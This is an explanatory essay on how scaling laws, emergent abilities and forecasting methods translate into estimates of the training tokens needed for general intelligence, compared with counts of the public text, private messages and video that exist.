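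Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps mostly come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a model must get all five digits of a sum right to score a point. If its chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. The score appears to jump even though the model's accuracy on each digit improved steadily.

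They tested this on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. The jump disappeared when they counted wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench appeared under just two measures, neither of which gives partial credit.

This is good evidence that many reported jumps were artefacts, but the gains still matter. A calculator that is right 59% of the time is much more useful than one that is right 3% of the time, even if the improvement was gradual.

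Some jumps in ability also remain when researchers change how they measure performance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval. Performance rose sharply only once the loss fell below a certain level, even when the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found similar thresholds in an artificial memory task. Models of most sizes gained an ability at about the same loss, and larger models needed fewer training examples to gain it. Such thresholds could help explain why a small drop in loss sometimes comes with a large gain in ability.

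Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) partly reconcile the two sides in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained hundreds of copies of small models to add long numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. At some sizes, the copies split into a group that could add numbers longer than any in training and a group that could not. The split remained when they used a continuous measure of error. The chance that a copy would succeed rose gradually with model size, so a lab that trains only one model of each size would see a sudden jump.

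A larger share of relevant data had a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues reset the final layers of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, in 80 different ways and trained each copy further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most copies scored near zero because they couldn't answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10% the copies split into two groups, and above 20% all scored around the level of random guessing or better. Much of this gain came from learning the format, so the experiment provides little evidence about deeper reasoning.

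### Knowledge and reasoning

Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets. For each budget, they looked for the best split between parameters and tokens on 19 sets of questions about general knowledge or computer code. Knowledge questions favoured larger models trained on less text, while code favoured smaller models trained on more text, so the evidence doesn't fit a simple division in which data supplies facts and something else supplies reasoning.

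Part of the difference came from the make-up of the corpus, since adding more code moved the best split for code towards larger models. But even with equal shares of relevant text, knowledge needed more parameters than code. Roberts and colleagues suggest this is because facts are harder to compress. They used code as a stand-in for reasoning, and ran the experiments on corpus make-up only at their smallest compute budget. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) also found that larger models gained more in knowledge than in reasoning, and that reasoning improved little above about 8 billion parameters.

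If code is a fair stand-in for reasoning, then with compute fixed, reasoning depends more on data than factual recall does. But the kind of data matters. In an experiment in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, training on 1 trillion tokens instead of 125 billion only marginally improved performance on school mathematics problems. The researchers attributed this to a shortage of good mathematical text in open corpora and concluded that adding general web text improves reasoning very little.

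Chess gives a different result. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes chess models trained on about 200 million to 52 billion tokens. Models of every size kept getting better at solving puzzles with more pretraining, which also seemed to give them a better starting point for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training program reinforces the attempts that score well. The results probably differ because every chess game contains examples of the skill in question, while most web pages contain no mathematics.

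The evidence that more data improves ability is therefore strongest for rare facts, where researchers have measured the relationship and also shown in an experiment that deleting documents lowered accuracy. A large enough model would probably learn many obscure facts from another 100 trillion tokens of ordinary web pages. The effect on its reasoning is far less certain and probably depends on how much reasoning the pages contain.

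## How forecasters get from scaling laws to a number of tokens

Nobody has measured how many tokens general intelligence takes, so every figure in the debate is an extrapolation. Forecasters have started from the growth from one model to the next, the compute that a developer can afford, the difficulty of a particular task, or the size of the human brain. Their estimates range from 10^12 to 10^26 tokens.

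### Extending the trend from GPT-3 and GPT-4

Gannon reached his target of 100 trillion tokens by rounding GPT-4's corpus to 10 trillion and multiplying by ten, the growth he saw since GPT-3. Nathan Labenz, his host on The Cognitive Revolution, justified the factor of ten with the Chinchilla rule. If each generation uses about 100 times more compute than the last, the rule calls for ten times more parameters and ten times more tokens.

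The same method gives a very different answer with better inputs. The published figure for GPT-3 is 300 billion tokens and the leaked figure for GPT-4 is 13 trillion, which is 43 times as many. Multiplying by 43 again gives about 560 trillion. With the rival figure of 6 trillion for GPT-4, the factor is 20 and the answer is 120 trillion.

The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was also probably unusual. Compute rose about 70-fold, which would require only about 8 times more data if the ratio of tokens to parameters stayed constant. But OpenAI trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter and, if the leak is right, GPT-4 on about 46 per active parameter. Most of the growth in data beyond a factor of 8 was a one-time correction to this ratio, and there is no reason to expect the next model to repeat it.

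Scott Alexander avoided this problem at Astral Codex Ten by ignoring the observed growth in data. He estimated that each generation costs about 30 times as much to train as the last. He used "generation" to mean a gap in scale like the one between GPT-3 and GPT-4, whatever OpenAI named the product. He then assumed that data grows as the square root of compute, or about 5.5 times per generation. Starting from 6 to 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4, this gives 33 to 71 trillion for the next generation, and he settled on around 50 trillion. The two generations after that would need about 275 trillion and 1,500 trillion.

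Gannon also estimated the data needed for a trillion-dollar training run, which would cost about 1% of the world's annual output and which he thought was near the limit of what anyone could spend. He expected such a run between 2029 and 2033 and calculated that it would need 8,500 times GPT-4's data, or 8.5 × 10^16 tokens. Labenz's rougher estimate was 10^16 tokens. Gannon's figure is doubtful because he counted better algorithms as extra compute and then increased the amount of text to match. A better algorithm lets a developer reach the same result with less compute, which doesn't obviously require more text.

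He also mentioned, however, that training a trillion-parameter model to handle a million tokens of context at once, instead of about 4,000, takes 5.6 times as much compute for the same corpus. A developer on a fixed budget who wants a long context therefore has to train on less text.

These are all forecasts of what AI companies will build, and none of them depends on how much data general intelligence needs.

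### Starting from a compute budget

A forecaster who knows how much compute a developer will have can skip the trend and calculate the corpus directly. Suppose the developer trains on r tokens for every parameter, so that N = D/r. Putting this into the rule C = 6 × N × D gives C = 6D²/r, and therefore

D = √(rC/6)

For GPT-4's leaked training compute of 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP and the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the formula gives 8.5 trillion tokens, reasonably close to the leaked 13 trillion. Larger compute budgets give the following figures.

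| Training compute | Multiple of GPT-4's | Tokens at r = 20 | Tokens at r = 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | about 50 | 58 trillion | 242 trillion |
| 10^28 FLOP | about 500 | 183 trillion | 764 trillion |
| 10^29 FLOP | about 5,000 | 577 trillion | 2,415 trillion |

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, estimated the ratio of 350 for a sparse model that uses one in 32 of its parameters for each token. He started with Meta's ratio of 40 for Llama 3 and multiplied it by 6, because one set of experiments suggested that a model this sparse needs six times as much text per active parameter. He then multiplied by 1.5 to allow for the increase in the ratio that Meta had found at larger compute budgets.

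Each of those numbers comes from an experiment, but nobody has tested their product, and results from other experiments conflict with it. Thompson's (2023) running list of published ratios includes a scaling law from the University of Warsaw under which the best ratio for sparse models falls as they grow, from 44 tokens per active parameter in a small model to 8 in one with a trillion active parameters. A ratio of 8 would reduce the corpus for 10^27 FLOP to 37 trillion tokens. At fixed compute, the corpus grows with the square root of the ratio, so a 44-fold difference in the ratio changes the corpus less than sevenfold.

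"Hundreds of trillions of tokens" is a sensible description of the most efficient training run at around 10^28 FLOP, but it isn't a threshold for general intelligence. With the same compute, a developer could make the model four times larger and train it on 46 trillion tokens instead of 183 trillion. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, the loss would rise by less than 0.003, about as much as if the developer had 40% less compute. A company spending billions of dollars would want to avoid that inefficiency, but such a small difference in loss hardly separates a generally intelligent model from one that isn't.

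A large corpus alone doesn't guarantee a capable model either. Thompson lists Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 600 million parameters, at 36 trillion training tokens. That is nearly three times the leaked figure for GPT-4, but nobody suggests that such a small model is close to general intelligence.

The weak point of this method is that the forecaster has to choose C, the amount of compute general intelligence takes, before the formula can give a token requirement. There have been two main attempts to estimate it.

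### Starting from a task: writing a scientific paper

The largest well-known estimate comes from Patel's debate, where the Skeptic puts the compute needed for an AI that can write a scientific paper at 10^35 FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, the formula above gives 5.8 × 10^17 tokens, nearly 60,000 times a corpus of 10 trillion. This is roughly in line with the Skeptic's shortfall of 100,000 times. Patel adds in a footnote that a developer could cover a slight shortage by making the model larger than the efficient size, but not a shortage this big. This agrees with the scaling formula, under which a larger model can reduce the data needed by a factor of about seven at most.

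The compute figure is based on the direct approach, a method that Barnett and Besiroglu proposed in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) to interpret a model's loss in practical terms. They assumed that a model is at least as competent as a human expert if an expert cannot tell their work apart. The method then estimates how long a text the model can produce before the expert can tell that a model wrote it.

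The link with loss is surprisingly direct. A perfect imitator would have a loss of E, the floor in the Chinchilla formula. The model's excess loss, L − E, equals the average evidence that each token gives an ideal judge about whether a person or the model wrote the text. (Information theorists call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) The judge starts with even odds and keeps adding up evidence. To reach odds of 10 to 1, the total has to reach the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3, so the judge needs to read about

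k = 2.3 / (L − E)

tokens. A model with an excess loss of 0.1 would give itself away after about 23 tokens, and one with an excess loss of 0.01 after about 230.

An ideal judge knows the exact probability that a person, or the model, would write each word. Real people don't, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply k by a slowdown factor, s. If s is 10, a human expert needs ten times as much text as the ideal judge. Barnett and Besiroglu described, but did not run, an experiment that could measure s, in which volunteers reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it.

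Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* puts the average scientific paper at about 5,600 tokens. For the slowdown factor, Epoch polled its staff and got a median of 53, with the 15th percentile at about 10 and the 85th at 290. With that paper length, odds of 10 to 1 and 20 training tokens per parameter, the three slowdown factors give the following requirements.

| Slowdown factor | Compute, original Chinchilla constants | Tokens | Compute, refitted constants | Tokens |
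|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP | 7 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^32 FLOP | 4 × 10^16 |
| 53 | 3 × 10^30 FLOP | 3,100 trillion | 4 × 10^28 FLOP | 350 trillion |
| 290 | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 12 trillion | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 trillion |

The Skeptic's 10^35 FLOP matches the top row with the original constants, so it corresponds to a judge much sharper than Epoch's staff thought typical and a fit that Besiroglu himself later helped to correct. The median judge and the corrected constants give 350 trillion tokens, which is about what people mean by "hundreds of trillions". This match means little, because the table covers five orders of magnitude in tokens, and most of that range comes from a staff poll about a quantity that nobody had measured.

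GPT-4 was trained with about as much compute and text as the bottom row lists, but it could not pass for a scientist. Barnett and Besiroglu's distribution had the same problem. It gave a noticeable probability to amounts of compute that developers had already used, so they adjusted it because no such AI had appeared. They called the estimate highly speculative and considered the required length k an even larger source of uncertainty than the scaling law.

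#### Why the result is an upper bound

The direct approach estimates how much compute would be enough for an AI, so it doesn't support the Skeptic's claim that an AI needs 10^35 FLOP. Passing for a human is a demanding standard, and an AI could be competent without meeting it. For example, a program can play superb Go in a style that no expert would mistake for a person's. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) criticized the paper for not making this more obvious, and described its result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound.

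There is also reason to think imitation is harder than the task itself. A scientist writing a paper can stop to think, look something up, or delete a bad paragraph. A model that imitates finished papers one token at a time has to produce the polished version on the first try. Letting it work through drafts would probably make the task much easier without changing the model's loss.

Epoch thought the bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high, as long as today's kind of model remains dominant. It tried to allow for this error by shrinking the distance between each estimate and 10^25 FLOP to five sevenths of its original size on a logarithmic scale. It chose that fraction by judgment. The adjustment turns 10^35 FLOP into about 10^32 and divides the number of tokens by 27.

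The bound could also be too low, which is why Epoch AI calls it soft. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to web text, and scientific reasoning might be harder for a model to learn than the average web page. A convincing imitation of existing papers also doesn't show that a model can discover something new, because a real paper depends on experiments done before anyone writes it.

#### The Turing-test version

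Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, made nearly the same calculation but tried to estimate the slowdown factor using data from Human or Not?, an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. Players were right 60% to 70% of the time after seeing an estimated 30 to 50 tokens, which implies they gained 0.01 to 0.03 units of evidence per token. An ideal judge of GPT-4 should have gained about 0.14 per token. This made the players 5 to 14 times slower than ideal, and Liu used a factor of 10.

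This is only slightly better than a poll. The game used several bots, including GPT-4, and its players were members of the public in a hurry. A trained reviewer who had a whole afternoon might be much closer to the ideal judge, or much further from it on long technical texts.

With a factor of 10, GPT-4 should survive for about 170 tokens, or 150 words. A typical 4,000-word paper is 27 times longer. Under the original Chinchilla constants, doubling the survival time takes about 100 times more compute, so surviving 27 times longer takes about 2 billion times more. Liu estimated that this would cost 200 years of the world's economic output and concluded that the first general intelligence would not be a scaled-up GPT. The essay doesn't give a number of tokens, but its compute estimate implies about 4 × 10^17, assuming 20 tokens per parameter.

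The price assumes the chips and algorithms of 2023. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten retrospective on an earlier forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, cites Epoch figures that put the combined growth of compute and algorithmic efficiency at a factor of 10.7 a year. At that pace, a factor of 2 billion takes about nine years. Nobody knows whether the pace can last that long, but "200 years of output" clearly overstates how far off such a model is.

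The reply is more convincing about cost than about data. Cheaper chips make a larger run affordable, but that run still needs more text. Only better algorithms might reduce the number of tokens needed.

### Starting from the brain

Other forecasters assumed that an AI as capable as a person would be about as large as a human brain, and asked how much data it takes to train something that size. The best-known example is by Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the compute needed for transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. For models built like today's, her formula is

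training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses in one subjective second, the time it takes to do what a person would do in a second. K × P^α is the number of training examples a model with P parameters needs, where K and α come from experiments (this α is not the one in the Chinchilla formula). H, the effective horizon length, is the average number of subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse.

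Cotra set F at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. To get P from F, she noted that existing networks perform between 1 and 100 operations per parameter each time they run, and that a model working at human speed would run between once every ten seconds and ten times a second. These ranges allow between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the number of synapses, or connections between nerve cells, in a human brain.

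The horizon length was her biggest uncertainty, and she considered anything from one second to several years plausible. A model that handles customer service calls learns mostly from short stretches of text, because a clumsy word can be spotted immediately, and she thought its horizon might be closer to one token than to several minutes. Planning a career or running a company might be different, because it can take years to tell whether a decision was right. The median compute requirement ranges from about 10^31 FLOP for short horizons to 10^38 for long ones.

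Her formula also implies an estimate of how much data is needed. Dividing total compute by F gives the amount of experience, roughly 10^15 subjective seconds for short horizons and 10^22 for long ones. At a reading speed of four words (about five tokens) per second, this comes to 5 × 10^15 and 5 × 10^22 tokens. The conversion is crude, especially for long horizons, where much of the experience would not be text.

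The higher figure also assumes that all of a model's training has the long horizon. In Cotra's customer service example, a developer trains a model on generic web text before training it on the job itself. If training for a long-horizon job works the same way, most of the training has a horizon of about one token, and the average horizon stays short.

Daniel Dewey's *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) makes a similar but shorter calculation. Dewey equated one second of brain activity with 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP and assumed about 10 FLOP per parameter, which gives 10^12 to 10^16 parameters. He cautiously assumed that the brain is like a model trained until it stops improving. An efficiently trained model has to be somewhat larger than that, so he doubled the parameter count. He then used a scaling law of the form that Kaplan and colleagues had proposed to get 10^12 to 10^26 data points,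 the widest range of these estimates.

Most of this range comes from Dewey's decision to cover every kind of task. Predicting text gives a model feedback on every token, while a long game may give it one bit of feedback at the end. Dewey let the constants in the law vary enough to include both. If the task is only text and the ratio is 20 tokens per parameter, his model sizes imply between 4 × 10^13 and 4 × 10^17 tokens. This range still spans a factor of 10,000, all from uncertainty about the brain. In mid-2022 Dewey added that the page felt out of date because it did not account for Chinchilla.

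He also meant the figures as upper bounds. He assumed that the brain uses its full capacity for each task and performs it as well as a network of that size could. Much smaller models had already matched people at recognising images and choosing moves in Go.

Simpler estimates base the number of parameters on the number of synapses in the brain. Thompson treats 500 trillion parameters as brain-scale and multiplies by 20 tokens per parameter to get 10,000 trillion tokens. Nesov assumed a sparse model with 250 trillion parameters, of which 8 trillion are active for any one token. At his ratio of 350 tokens per active parameter, it would need 2,700 trillion tokens.

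#### The objection that efficient is not the same as necessary

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who otherwise liked Cotra's framework, objected that scaling laws show how to divide a given amount of compute between parameters and data, not how much data a model needs to be useful. A model with around 10^15 parameters and 10^15 data points might be far better than it needs to be, and one with 10^13 of each might already be good enough. The objection applies to every estimate that multiplies the parameter count of a brain-sized model by a ratio of data to parameters.

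One answer is that evolution presumably favoured efficient brains too, so an efficiently trained model of the same size is a fair comparison. Kokotajlo doubted this because a developer can freely trade model size against training length, while an animal with a longer childhood is more likely to die before it reproduces. Evolution may therefore have produced brains with many synapses that learn from little experience. If so, brain size is a poor guide to how much data a brain-sized model needs.

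Kokotajlo conceded that the evidence from GPT models was mixed. Extrapolating their progress at predicting text suggested that they would match people only at around 10^15 parameters and data points, but their progress on other tests suggested that they would be useful well before then.

### The estimates side by side

| Estimate | What the figure describes | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander | the model after GPT-4 | 5 × 10^13 |
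| Compute formula, r = 20 | an efficient run of 10^27 FLOP | 6 × 10^13 |
| Gannon | the model after GPT-4 | 10^14 |
| Compute formula, r = 350 | an efficient run of 10^27 FLOP, very sparse model | 2 × 10^14 |
| Alexander | two and three generations after GPT-4 | 3 × 10^14 and 1.5 × 10^15 |
| Direct approach, median judge | imitating a scientific paper | 4 × 10^14 (refitted constants) or 3 × 10^15 (original) |
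| Nesov | a sparse model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses | 3 × 10^15 |
| Cotra | a brain-sized model, short to long horizons | 5 × 10^15 to 5 × 10^22 |
| Thompson | a dense model of 500 trillion parameters | 10^16 |
| Gannon | a trillion-dollar training run | 8.5 × 10^16 |
| Liu | imitating a scientific paper | 4 × 10^17 |
| Patel's Skeptic | writing a scientific paper | 6 × 10^17 |
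| Dewey | matching the brain on any one-second task | 10^12 to 10^26 |

The estimates around 10^14 tokens agree fairly well, but they mostly apply to the next model or two, not to general intelligence. Only the estimates based on a task or a brain are meant to show what a given level of ability requires, and they differ by many orders of magnitude.

One reason is that loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small disagreement about how good the model has to be becomes a huge disagreement about data. Under the original Chinchilla constants, a judge ten times sharper raises the compute requirement about 3 million times and the token requirement about 1,800 times. Cotra's long horizons have a similar effect, because a guess about how long it takes to learn from a decision multiplies the answer by up to 100 million.

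The forecasts also differ because they assume algorithms from different dates. Astral Codex Ten puts algorithmic progress at about a factor of three a year, while Cotra had expected about 30%. If this progress reduces the parameters and tokens needed by the same factor, a token requirement calculated with 2020 methods would be about 27 times too high by 2026, and Cotra's short-horizon figure of 5,000 trillion tokens would fall to a little under 200 trillion.

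## Counts of how much text and other data exists

Training on hundreds of trillions of tokens depends partly on whether that much text exists. The best-known count comes from Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, who first published it in 2022 and heavily revised it in 2024. They estimate the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

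### How Epoch AI reached 300 trillion

The 2024 version starts from the indexed web, meaning the pages that a search engine has on file. Google doesn't publish the size of its index, so Villalobos and colleagues inferred it from search results. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. They repeated this with 100 words, from common to rare, and got a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The result depends on the source of the counts, since Google's ordinary search page gives numbers about half as large as the interface for programmers, which they used.

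At roughly 7,000 bytes of text per page and four bytes per token, 250 billion pages hold about 440 trillion tokens. The study estimates 510 trillion because its simulation draws each quantity from a range instead of multiplying single values. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that only 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to train on, which leaves 50 to 200 trillion tokens. They then multiplied this by three to five, because a developer can train on the same text several times before it stops helping much.

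The figure of 300 trillion tokens includes repetition. Dividing it by three to five gives 60 to 100 trillion unique tokens, which is a safer figure to compare with requirements from the Chinchilla formula because the formula assumes that every token is new.

Epoch AI estimated when developers would use up the stock by projecting the size of the largest training sets in two ways, from past growth and from expected compute at 20 tokens per parameter, and weighting the two equally. The resulting 80% interval runs from 2026 to 2032, with a median of 2028. A training run that used the whole stock would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, over 2,000 times the leaked figure for GPT-4. If developers used five times as many tokens per parameter to make their models cheaper to run, Epoch AI expected the text to run out in 2027, and if they used 100 times as many, in 2025. For comparison, Thinking Machines Lab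 trained Inkling, an open model it released in July 2026, on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, according to Willison (2026).

The 2022 version gave much earlier dates for running out of high-quality text. Its median was 2024, but the summary in *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) gives "before 2026", and Fortune (2024) reported a 2026 cutoff. That version counted only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, about half from the web and half from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Others showed that models can reuse text, which raised it another two to five times. Epoch AI has kept the 2024 figure on its website, and it was still in general use in the summer of 2026.

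New writing adds to the stock of text slowly. Epoch AI's later work assumes that public text grows by about 7% a year, which adds 50% by 2030 but takes 34 years to multiply the stock by ten. Training sets for language models had been growing by more than 50% a year when Epoch's first version came out. Even 7% may be too high, since the size of Google's index rose and fell over the previous decade without a clear trend. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that dead links may cancel out much of the growth (most studies find that 2% to 16% of links break each year), or that Google may keep its index at a size it can afford.

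### Why raw and usable counts differ

Some public collections seem to hold hundreds of trillions of tokens. Most of their text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit project that, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), has copied over 300 billion web pages and adds 3 to 5 billion a month. But Epoch AI counted only 75 billion different web addresses in it, so the project has copied each page about four times on average.

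Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, extracted 240 trillion tokens from everything Common Crawl had collected before 2023. Their best training set kept only 3.8 trillion of these tokens (1.6%), because discarding the rest made better models. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens from this set scored 64% on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% after training with 6.6 times more compute. In smaller training runs, changing only the filter moved the score between 35% and 44%.

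*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, records how many documents remained after each cleaning step.

| Step | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl up to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| Remove spam, adult content, badly formed pages and languages other than English | 38.8 billion |
| Remove exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Remove near-copies | 9.8 billion |
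| Remove long passages that recur across the collection | 9.7 billion, with 14% less text |

The remaining documents contain 8.14 trillion tokens. A separate search for academic PDFs found 238 million files, but these added less than a trillion tokens after cleaning. The first step removed so much mainly because of the language filter. About 45% of Common Crawl is in English, so roughly a third of the English pages passed, which is within Epoch AI's range of 10% to 40%.

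Even the raw count depends on the software that separates a page's text from its menus, advertisements and code. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports extracting about 100 billion tokens per crawl with a simple method and 45 billion with a careful one. Removing duplicates then eliminated 40% of the remaining pages. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) notes that the text Common Crawl itself extracted from 2013 to 2024 takes up 751 terabytes, compared with about 5,900 terabytes for the original pages.

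Duplicates also inflate the sizes of collections that developers have already filtered. FineWeb, a widely used set of English web pages, had 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and has since grown to more than 18.5 trillion, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). Removing all duplicates would have cut the 2024 version to 3 or 4 trillion. Models trained on the fully deduplicated text did worse, probably because good pages get copied more often than junk, so FineWeb's makers left many copies in. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) estimates that only 1.0 trillion of DataComp-LM's 3.8 trillion tokens are unique. Its own collection has 4.4 trillion unique tokens from the web, plus 1.9 trillion that models wrote.

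RedPajama-2, another public collection, has two published sizes for the same reason. Li and colleagues list it at 30 trillion tokens, its size after cleaning. *RedPajama* (2024) describes a release of over 100 trillion tokens, most of it raw text with quality scores that users can filter by.

Nobody has publicly assembled close to 100 trillion unique, usable tokens, so the upper part of Epoch AI's estimate relies on pages that Common Crawl has never copied. *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024), a separate count by the blog Educating Silicon, reaches a similar total. It estimates that there are 60 to 160 trillion tokens of good web text in all languages and 21 trillion in every book ever published. Academic articles add only about 1 trillion, and US federal court records add 2.7 trillion, though downloading those records at ten cents a page would cost around a billion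 dollars. The blog concludes that developers might reach 100 to 200 trillion tokens of public text in all. This adds only limited support to Epoch AI's estimate, because most of the total is web text and the author calls the reasoning behind that figure extremely crude.

### Private messages and email

People have written far more in private than on the public web. Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text is on closed platforms by dividing the amount on each of four social networks by that network's share of web traffic. The four estimates ranged from 140 trillion to 3,000 trillion tokens, and they took an average of 760 trillion.

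For instant messages, they started with the 100 billion a day that Meta's apps handled in 2020 and an average length of 5.66 words. They converted that length to 4.5 tokens, which must be a mistake, since a token is usually shorter than a word. The correct figure is about seven tokens, which gives about 260 trillion tokens a year instead of their 165 trillion. They put the total stock at over 1,000 trillion. Educating Silicon estimates 650 trillion for all messaging apps, assuming that half the messages are extra copies sent to members of group chats and that companies keep about three years of history.

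The email figures depend mostly on how much email is spam or mass mailing. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that 10% of emails are unique and contain 50 words each, which gives about 625 trillion tokens a year. Educating Silicon estimates 1,200 trillion tokens for all stored email. Each of these numbers could be off by a factor of ten or more.

Adding closed platforms and messages to a high estimate of the indexed web gives about 3,000 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the additional data would postpone the shortage by only a year and a half, because training sets were growing so fast. They doubted that anyone would use all of it, because training on private messages would be a grave breach of privacy, competing companies hold different parts of it, and models probably learn less from six-word messages than from web pages.

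### Images, audio and video

In a 2024 study of whether AI training could keep growing until 2030, Epoch AI also estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. It treated each image or second of video as 22 text tokens, for a total of roughly 400 trillion tokens. The figure of 22 comes from an efficient image encoder that represents a picture with 32 symbols from a smaller vocabulary than a text model's. Chameleon, a model Meta trained on text and images, uses 1,024 tokens per image.

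YouTube had about 14.7 billion public videos in 2024, averaging a little over ten minutes, or 9 trillion seconds in total. The number of tokens this represents depends heavily on the conversion rate from seconds of video to tokens.

| Way of counting | Tokens on YouTube |
|---|---|
| Transcribed speech only (Educating Silicon) | 7 trillion |
| 2 tokens per second, the bottom of Epoch AI's range | 18 trillion |
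| 22 tokens per second, its central guess | 200 trillion |
| 290 tokens per second, the top of its range | 2,600 trillion |

These rates mostly reflect how compactly software can store a picture. Epoch AI found little research on how much a language model would learn from the picture. At 22 tokens per second, an hour of dashcam footage counts the same as an hour of lectures.

The amount of video is uncertain too. YouTube accounts for about 7% of internet traffic. In the 2024 revision of the data study, Villalobos and colleagues took this to mean that the internet holds about 14 times as much video as YouTube does. In the study of growth to 2030, Epoch AI took the same 7% as a sign that there isn't much more video elsewhere.

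Epoch AI estimated that public audio recordings amount to 50 to 100 trillion tokens, based on up to a trillion seconds of audio at nearly 100 tokens per second. These tokens encode the sound itself, including voices and music. Speech contains at most four or five text tokens per second, so transcripts of the same recordings would contain less than a twentieth as many tokens.

Epoch AI projected that 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens would be available by 2030, counting all these sources and several passes over the data. The top of this range depends on generous assumptions. Epoch AI started with 2,000 trillion tokens of text and 4,000 trillion of images and video, assumed that both would double by 2030, discarded 80% as poor quality, and counted the rest ten times, once for each training pass.

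Gannon's tally also included genomics. Astronomy and genomics together produce files equivalent to about 10^18 tokens at face value. But at most 0.4% of the human genome varies from person to person, and Epoch AI expects that removing the repetition would shrink biological sequence databases to tens of trillions of tokens.

### Who can use the data

A developer can't use all the text that exists, even on the public web. Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login, and therefore much of social media. The crawler that gathered PDFs for Olmo 3 didn't bypass paywalls, and it obeyed robots.txt, a file in which website owners list the pages they don't want automated programs to copy. According to the think tank IFP, platforms are closing off access, privacy laws are becoming stricter and copyright holders are resisting. It is hard to say how many tokens these restrictions remove.

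Epoch AI expected copyright to have little effect on the total volume of text, since individual bloggers can rarely afford to sue and large publishers can sell licences. OpenAI had already signed agreements with Stack Overflow, The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media. The loss could be more serious for books and reputable news, which are a small share of all text but a large share of carefully edited text.

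The shortage is worse in some languages. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, compared with 49% for English, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). That share of Epoch AI's 510 trillion raw tokens is fewer than 7 trillion. Much of what Chinese speakers write is on closed platforms. Educating Silicon estimates that the social network Weibo alone holds 38 trillion tokens. WeChat and Douyin, two of the largest Chinese platforms, don't share data with outside developers, and publishers have begun to ban AI training on their work. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build national training datasets by 2028 for fields such as manufacturing and health care. Chinese developers can also train on English text, so the shortage limits what their models learn from Chinese sources more than it limits the total size of their training data.

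### Data made to order

Developers can also pay people to produce data. In July 2026, OpenAI researcher Will Depue published the essay *A Stargate for Data*, which calls for a data effort on the scale of Stargate, OpenAI's project to build giant data centres. Depue estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text and expects AI companies to reach the limits of that supply soon. By Depue's count, these companies already spend about $7 billion a year on outside data suppliers, and Depue predicts that spending will exceed $100 billion a year by 2030. Depue suggests licensing private archives, buying companies for their records, persuading others to stop deleting theirs, and hiring experts to write down knowledge that nobody has recorded.

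Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, or about 90 trillion tokens, and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. At that rate, $100 billion would buy fewer than 50 trillion tokens, which is less text than the internet already holds.

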